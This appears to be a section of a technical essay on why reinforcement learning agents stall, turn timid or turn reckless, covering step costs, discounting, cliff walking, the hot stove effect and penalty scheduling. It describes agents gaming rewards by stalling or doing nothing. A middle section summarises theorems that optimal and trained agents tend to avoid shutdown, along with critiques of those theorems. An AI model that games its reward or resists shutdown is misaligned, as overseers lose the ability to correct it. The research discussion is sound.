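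In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller tested a later version of Lc0, 0.27, against databases of perfect play, but they didn't measure delay either. They counted any move that preserved a win as correct, however slow. By that standard, a strong network searching 400 positions per move made no mistakes in 24,692 positions with a king and rook against a king. This is the ending that took Lc0 almost 50 moves in Brausch's game. A program could get the same perfect score and still move its pieces back and forth until the game was drawn, and Haque and colleagues didn't establish how often that would happen.

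A theory from robotics matches this behaviour. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train a backup controller that brings a robot back to a small safe region before it can fail. Without discounting, a policy is worth 1 if it reaches the region safely and 0 if it doesn't, so all successful policies have the same value, however long they take. An action is optimal as long as the robot can still arrive safely afterwards. A robot that can wait safely could therefore take an optimal action at every step and never arrive. Yun and colleagues point out that a complete policy must also ensure arrival in finite time.

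With discounting, a safe arrival after N steps is worth γᴺ, so the best policy takes the fastest safe route. This holds for any γ between 0 and 1, so in theory even a tiny discount breaks the ties between faster and slower safe routes. In practice, the difference may be smaller than the error in a learned value estimate. At γ = 0.9999, a delay of 100 steps reduces the value of arriving by only 1 per cent.

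The proof also assumes that each action has a fully predictable result. If results are uncertain, discounting can favour a faster but less safe route. Suppose one route reaches the region for certain in 20 steps, and another reaches it in 5 steps with 95 per cent probability and otherwise fails. At γ = 0.99, the certain route has a value of 0.82 and the risky one 0.90. The certain route has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.9966. The program can avoid this problem by using a prediction of the remaining time only to choose between moves with equal chances of success.

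### When acting could lose what is secured

In the Atari game Tennis, the agent can avoid losing points by never serving. Random play in Tennis and Pitfall loses far more points than it wins, so early in training the agent learns to do nothing and keep its score of zero. The developers had introduced time limits partly for such games, but *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* reports that agents learn to do nothing even with a limit, which makes sense because a score of zero is still better than a negative one when the episode ends. Gran Turismo Sophy had more to lose than these agents when it followed a fast car instead of overtaking.

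Fighting games make the same trade-off easier to see. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained for one-on-one fights in the commercial game *Blade & Soul*. A fight lasts at most three minutes, or 1,800 steps. A win adds 10 points and a loss subtracts 10. The agent also gains points for damaging its opponent and loses points for taking damage. Before any reweighting, each fighter's full health is worth 10 points.

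Oh and colleagues changed three more settings to produce aggressive, balanced and defensive styles. The distance penalty grows with the gap between the fighters.

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight on own health : opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Distance penalty | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average length of a fight | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |
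| Win rate against a baseline agent | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| Wins–losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

The defensive agent's fights lasted, on average, a tenth of a second less than the time limit, so nearly all of them must have run to the end. Its 6:4 ratio of health weights helps explain this, because the agent breaks even only when it deals one and a half times as much damage as it takes. Against an equally good opponent, exchanging blows lowers its return, so it does better to keep its distance and protect its health.

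A higher step cost seems to shorten fights, but the figures can't show how much of the change it caused. From the balanced agent to the aggressive one, the step cost doubles and the distance penalty rises tenfold. All three settings change between the defensive and balanced agents. The distance penalty could easily matter more than the step cost, because for the aggressive agent it is larger whenever the fighters are more than four units apart. Isolating the effect of the step cost would have required agents that differed only in that setting.

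Together, the agents won 62 per cent of their 34 games against five professional players, with an average reaction delay of 230 milliseconds to match the professionals. The aggressive agent's record of 11 wins and one loss is not good evidence that a step cost makes an agent stronger. Oh and colleagues learned from interviews after the preliminary games that people often need breaks between exchanges, and this agent never allowed them one. Against the baseline agent, which needs no breaks, it had the lowest win rate of the three. Two of the professionals also chose how many games to play against each style.

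Halina and Guzdial (2022) give more direct evidence about the step penalty in *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI*. They trained three agents in FightingICE, a simpler fighting game built for research, with rewards of 1,000 points for winning, −1,000 for losing and 100 for landing a suitable hit. They found by experiment that each agent also needed a penalty of 1 per step to behave reasonably. The penalty was meant to stop the agents from stalling or repeating the same loop of actions. They don't give results for agents trained without it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

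They trained three other agents without a step cost, rewarding them first for behaving differently from one another and then for winning. In a tournament between the six agents, those without a step cost won 85 of their 150 matches, while those with one won 60. An agent can therefore learn to fight without a step cost if something else in its training gets it to try a wide range of actions.

### Do optimal agents avoid endings in general?

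A mathematical result suggests that long horizons give agents a broader reason to keep an episode going. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask which actions are best for most reward functions, rather than for one chosen by a designer. They represent the end of an episode as a terminal state that the agent can never leave and that gives its own fixed reward at every step. They prove that policies which maximise average reward per step tend to avoid a given terminal state if the agent could settle in a larger set of other states instead.

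The argument relies on symmetry. If we rearrange the same rewards among the states in every possible way, the highest one lands on the terminal state in only a minority of cases. Suppose an agent can either end the episode or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, and can stay forever in whichever room it picks. The rewards of the terminal state, the corridor and the rooms are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that ending the episode is best is then

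1/2 − γ/4

At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the terminal state and the corridor are equally likely to be better. At γ = 0.9, ending the episode is best in 27.5 per cent of cases. As γ approaches 1, the share falls to 25 per cent, because only the place where the agent settles matters, and the terminal state is one of four such places. With 99 rooms, that limit would be 1 per cent.

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the result to Pac-Man. For most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score, policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid dying immediately. Avoiding death in Pac-Man isn't stalling, since the player has to survive to do anything else.

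The proof covers average reward, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. For any particular reward function in a finite task, the same policy is also optimal once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the rewards.

A more serious limitation is that designers don't choose reward functions at random. Training usually gives zero reward after an episode ends, whereas the theorem treats the terminal state's reward like any other. The sign reversal that step costs can cause is therefore an exception to the tendency. Many designers also put the main reward at the end, as in Queue of Cars. These reward functions are among the minority that favour ending the episode, so the theorem gives no reason to expect stalling under them.

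*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the argument from optimal policies to agents that learn a goal in training. Many goals may fit the agent's training equally well. In a new situation, most of them favour avoiding shutdown, and the proportion rises with γ. The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is a random choice among those that fit, and that the new situation can't lead back to any state seen in training. It also assumes that rewards are never negative, which excludes the sign reversal.

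Critics question whether what is optimal for an agent predicts what it will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve its goals and what it will pursue. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, which is far stronger than the claim that a game-playing agent avoids losing.

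Turner has also argued that trained policies don't generally optimise reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) relies on these theorems but accepts his point as a caution about applying them to trained systems. It leaves open whether today's leading AI systems represent shutdown as a bad outcome. For the agents in this section, the specific rewards are a better guide to their behaviour than the theorems. The hopper had a survival bonus and the defensive fighter had lopsided health weights, and either would favour stalling even if most reward functions did not.

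### The limits of a step cost

A step cost can discourage stalling, but it penalises waiting that protects a win as much as pointless waiting. Suppose a fighter who is ahead can stay away from the opponent for the remaining 600 steps and win 95 per cent of the time, or attack, finish within 100 steps and win 85 per cent of the time. With 10 points for a win, −10 for a loss and no discounting, waiting has an expected return of 9 points and attacking 7. Because attacking saves 500 steps, a step cost above 0.004 makes it the better choice. The agent then finishes sooner but loses three times as often. Halina and Guzdial left the step cost out for their second group of agents because they didn't want to rule out strategies that win when time runs out.

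A step cost may also be too small to stop a losing agent from stalling. Discounting shrinks later losses, so an agent that expects to lose has a reason to delay. Oh and colleagues used γ = 0.995, so postponing a certain loss of 10 points by one step gains 0.05 points. Even the aggressive agent's step cost is only 0.008, so if we ignore the other rewards, that agent should prolong any fight it is sure to lose.

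For an agent with a survival bonus, a step cost reduces the bonus, and a long horizon narrows the range of step costs that work. Suppose the bonus is 1 point per step, finishing earns 50 and failing loses 10. At γ = 0.99, the step cost must exceed 0.5 to make the agent finish as soon as it can. But early in training the agent may not know how to finish, and if the step cost is above 1.1, it then does better by failing immediately than by carrying on. At γ = 0.999, the usable range shrinks to between 0.95 and 1.01. Removing the survival bonus removes the need for a step cost, because at any γ below 1 a reward of 50 is then worth more now than later.

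## Whether the reward or the training process is the cause

In the last example, the same step cost could make failing immediately the better choice for a beginner but finishing the better choice for a skilled agent. The designer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether to change the reward or the training.

### From a timid agent to a timid optimum

Suppose a driving agent refuses to overtake, and its designer concludes that the collision penalty is too high. This conclusion rests on three assumptions:

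1. The designer is watching the learned policy, without random moves added by the training algorithm.
2. Training found the best policy, or nearly the best, for the objective that the algorithm optimised.
3. That objective was the expected return from the designer's reward, with the intended discount factor, penalty and time limit.

If all of these conditions hold, refusing to overtake earns the highest expected return. But training can settle on a local optimum, a policy that beats every similar policy but is still far from the best. It can also lose a good policy it had already found. The algorithm may also optimise something slightly different from the designer's reward, for example by treating a time limit the agent can't see as a real ending.

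Even a sound version of the argument doesn't show which setting is responsible. By the break-even rule, the agent may refuse to overtake because D is high, because it has a lot of future reward to lose, because doing so gains little, or because it drives so badly that a crash is likely. Lowering the penalty makes it more willing to overtake in every case. If the cause is bad driving, this leads to more crashes without improving the driving.

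### Walking beside a cliff

In a standard textbook example called cliff walking, two algorithms learn different routes from the same reward. An agent crosses a grid, usually 4 squares high and 12 wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. There is no discounting. During learning, the agent picks a move at random 10 per cent of the time (ε = 0.1) and otherwise makes the move it currently rates highest, a method called ε-greedy exploration.

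The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves. An algorithm called Q-learning learns this route. Another, called Sarsa, learns a detour through the upper part of the grid, which takes 17 moves if the agent goes along the top row. The algorithms differ in one term of the target toward which they adjust the value of a move:

Q-learning: target = r + γ × (value of the best next move)

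Sarsa: target = r + γ × (value of the next move the agent actually makes)

Q-learning values each move as if the agent will never make another random one, whereas Sarsa's estimates include the random moves. A quarter of random moves go toward the cliff, so an agent on the edge has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling at each square. Over ten squares, the chance of falling is about 22 per cent and the expected loss is more than 22 points, while taking the top row adds only 4 moves.

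Sarsa's detour is therefore the right route for an agent that slips. It earns more during training than Q-learning's route along the edge, because the Q-learning agent keeps falling off. By a rough calculation, the edge becomes the better route only when ε is below about 0.8 per cent. If the designer gradually reduces ε to zero, both algorithms converge on the edge. But if the designer stops Sarsa's training at ε = 0.1 and then switches off the random moves, the agent keeps taking the detour even though it no longer slips.

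The 100-point penalty does not cause this, because without random moves the agent never falls, and the edge is the best route whatever the size of the penalty. PPO, which trained many of the agents in earlier sections, has the same issue because it also estimates a policy's returns with the policy's randomness included.

### Optimistic and pessimistic estimates

Q-learning is itself biased towards uncertain options. Suppose one option ends the episode with 0 points, while another leads to a choice of ten moves, each with rewards that average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Ending the episode is slightly better. But after the agent has tried each move once, the highest of the ten rewards is about 1.44 on average, and Q-learning uses the highest estimate as the value of reaching that choice. The agent therefore prefers the noisy option until more experience corrects the estimates.

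Many algorithms counter this overestimation with pessimistic estimates, which can make the agent cautious instead. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) describes an algorithm that lowers its estimates of uncertain returns by an amount that depends on a coefficient, β. Bootstrapping carries pessimism about later steps back into the estimates for earlier ones. In the test task, a moving point must reach a target on the far side of a danger zone. Under the task's reward, a risk-neutral agent should go straight through and a risk-averse one should go around. The pessimism produced risk-averse behaviour even though the reward was unchanged. The test used only one training run for each value of β, so it illustrates the direction of the effect but can't measure its size.

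### The hot stove effect

An agent can also become risk-averse because it stops collecting evidence. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. A learner that repeats its successes will retry an option it has overrated and correct the mistake, but it has little reason to retry one it has underrated, so that mistake lasts. This affects risky options most because their results vary more, which makes misleadingly bad early results more likely.

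This can happen even if the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) gives an example in which payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples the option twice, then takes ten more samples if those two payoffs average more than 0 and only one more otherwise. It then averages all the payoffs it has seen.

This final average is −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up with a negative average, because a first impression of +1 shrinks to 1/6 on average after ten more samples, but an impression of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after one more. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias is five times as large. Estimates of a fixed payoff have no such bias, so the learner tends to prefer a fixed payoff to a risky option with the same mean. The bias fades if the learner keeps sampling.

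Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove that ε-greedy exploration can produce an extreme version of this preference. Their agent chooses repeatedly between a certain payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. If ε shrinks toward zero slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring, the probability that it picks the certain payoff approaches 1, although both options have the same mean. In simulations, the preference also lasted a long time when the gamble had a higher mean, with payoffs spread evenly between −1 and 1.2.

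Two corrections provably restore risk neutrality under certain conditions. One adds a bonus to the estimated value of options the agent has rarely tried. The other divides each reward by the square root of the probability of choosing the action that produced it, which gives more weight to rewards from actions the agent was unlikely to choose. Dividing by the probability itself would make the estimates unbiased, but in simulations it made the algorithm risk-loving, so unbiased estimates are not enough to make a learner risk-neutral.

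Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning makes a learner more willing to take risks, but also makes it persist longer with options that really are bad.

Crashes can reverse the effect because they are rare and severe. Suppose a manoeuvre gains 1 point 99 times in 100 and otherwise causes a crash that loses 200, for an average loss of about 1 point. After 50 attempts, about 60 per cent of agents have never crashed. They estimate the manoeuvre's value at +1, so too little experience makes them reckless, at least until their first crash.

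### Penalties before the first success

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, gave each simulated vehicle 1 point for reaching its goal and subtracted 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The vehicle could then continue and collect further penalties. They warn that early in training, a vehicle moving at random is much more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its goal. The value estimates can then become too pessimistic, and training makes actions such as accelerating less likely. The agents may learn to stay on the road by not moving.

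Driving well earns far more reward than freezing. A vehicle that stays where it is earns nothing, while the agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained reached 99.8 per cent of their goals in 10,000 unseen scenarios. Fewer than 0.8 per cent collided or left the road. With their γ of 0.99, reaching the goal is still worth about 0.4 points at the end of a 91-step episode.

A beginner, though, may actually do better by freezing than by driving. If random driving reaches the goal in 5 per cent of episodes and incurs one penalty in 60 per cent, its average return is −0.40 before discounting. An agent that freezes has a higher return but, like the hopper that stood still, gets no practice. Its estimate of the return from driving can be accurate for its present skill, unlike the estimate of a learner affected by the hot stove effect.

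Cornelisse and colleagues recommend ensuring that agents receive enough positive reward along with the penalties, especially early in training. A sufficiently large entropy coefficient, which rewards randomness in the policy, can do this by keeping the agents exploring. Another option is to remove vehicles that collide but not penalize them, so that a crash earns zero, the same as standing still, and the first accidental success stands out. They report no experiment that compares training with and without these measures.

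Roboticists have run into the same difficulty. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) suggests that an agent given a large fixed penalty may at first respond only to the penalty and quickly settle on a local optimum. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a four-legged robot could learn to stand still because this reduced several penalties at once. The developers multiplied the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from 0 to 1, so that the robot learned to walk before the penalties took full effect. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) instead adds a reward for moving toward the target and removes it after a few training iterations, so that it doesn't constrain the final policy.

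### Forgetting the fall

Agents can also learn caution and then lose it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built a small game called Adventure Seeker to show this. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, with positions running from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and starts between 0.25 and 0.75. Each move shifts the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of similar size. The reward at each step equals the player's position. A player who passes either end falls off, and the episode ends.

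The best policy moves right when the player is below some threshold and left when the player is above it. At γ = 0.99, for example, a player who moves from 0.5 to 0.9 and stays close to it has a return of about 83 and almost never falls. A player who always moves right falls after about 50 steps, with a return of about 29.

DQN quickly learned a good policy, but as training continued, it collapsed into always moving right. DQN learns from a store of recent experience, and once the agent stops falling, newer experience replaces the old falls. The network then trains only on positions where higher was better, and its estimates near the edge can drift upward until the agent falls again. A larger termination penalty doesn't solve this, because the penalties disappear from the store along with the falls.

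The remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability F that a state will soon lead to a catastrophe. Half of its training examples come from a separate, permanent store of the states that came just before each past catastrophe. The algorithm subtracts λF from DQN's target, where λ is a fear factor set by the designer. In Adventure Seeker, with λ = 40 and a warning distance of five steps, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a short warning distance sometimes left too little time to keep the pole up, so the experiment used 20 steps.

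They also tested the method on three Atari games and counted each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agents with a fear model scored more and died less often. In Seaquest, they scored more but died about as often. In Freeway, ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with a fear model learned to cross the road.

The fear model also penalises the agent before the catastrophe happens, so these results don't isolate the benefit of remembering. When Lipton and colleagues replayed past catastrophes more often without that early penalty, the method worked no better than ordinary DQN. The relapse itself is stronger evidence for forgetting, since the agent went from a good policy to a much worse one while the reward stayed the same.

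A fear penalty can also cause timidity. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy visits danger states with probability at most q, a penalty of weight λ lowers the average reward per step by at most λq. With λ = 40 and q = 1 per cent, that limit is 0.4 in a game with a maximum reward of 1 point per step. The guarantee is weak for tasks such as racing, where the best policy often has to go near danger.

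### Telling the causes apart

Four tests can help a designer find out why an agent is timid. The same tests apply to a reckless agent, with the roles reversed.

| Test | Points to the reward | Points to training |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the best policy in a small model | It is as timid as the agent | It is bolder |
| Continue training from a bold policy | Boldness fades and return rises | Boldness lasts and earns more than timidity |
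| Train longer | Timidity lasts (weak evidence) | Timidity fades and return rises |
| Vary γ, D or the time limit alone | Behaviour switches near the predicted break-even value | Behaviour switches elsewhere or depends on the random seed |

The cause is easiest to identify in small models. In cliff walking and Adventure Seeker, the best policy differs from what Sarsa and DQN learned, so training is the cause. In the coin bet from the first section, the best policy stakes everything, so the reward explains why the agent bet recklessly, and training explains why it staked less than the maximum. But a small model may leave out whatever matters in the full task.

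Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, come closest to properly testing the effect of starting from a bold policy. They trained agents on simulated control tasks without penalties, then added a penalty for large actions and continued training. These agents kept or improved their task performance in almost all cases. Agents trained with the penalty from the start often got stuck reducing it and neglected the task, for example when they had to spin an object with a simulated finger. The advantage of the agents first trained without the penalty over those trained with it throughout grew with the penalty's weight.

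They also tried resetting either the network or the stored experience at the switch. Resetting the experience made little difference, so the advantage came mainly from what the network had already learned. Both groups had the same full reward, so in the tasks where only the agents with a head start succeeded, the penalty had not made neglecting the task optimal.

If a bold policy fades during this test, the designer has to check the return before concluding that the reward is the cause. A falling return would suggest that training is destroying a good policy, as in Adventure Seeker. The same check is needed when an agent trains longer. In the highway run described by Rachum and colleagues, the agent became less careful over time but gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from collisions. An agent staying timid is weak evidence about the cause, because a frozen driver may never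 start moving however long training lasts.

Varying one setting at a time is the most common test, but it can mislead because the settings also affect learning. Freitag and colleagues left collision penalties out of a robot navigation task because, in their trials, the penalties mainly hindered exploration and didn't improve the final policies. If an agent takes more risks when D is lower, the lower penalty may have changed the best policy or only helped the agent find it. The Gran Turismo experiments that removed collision penalties showed that the penalties restrained the agents, but didn't distinguish between these explanations. Changing γ has the same problem. In the offline experiments by Hu and colleagues, a lower γ improved some robots' scores by reducing errors in the value estimates.

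A designer can test whether the reward or the training process made an agent timid by training a new agent with a low termination penalty, then restoring the original penalty and continuing training. If the new agent becomes timid and its return rises, the original penalty favours timidity. If it stays bold and gets a higher return than the timid agent did under that penalty, the training process was the cause, and the designer can keep the penalty but introduce it later in training.
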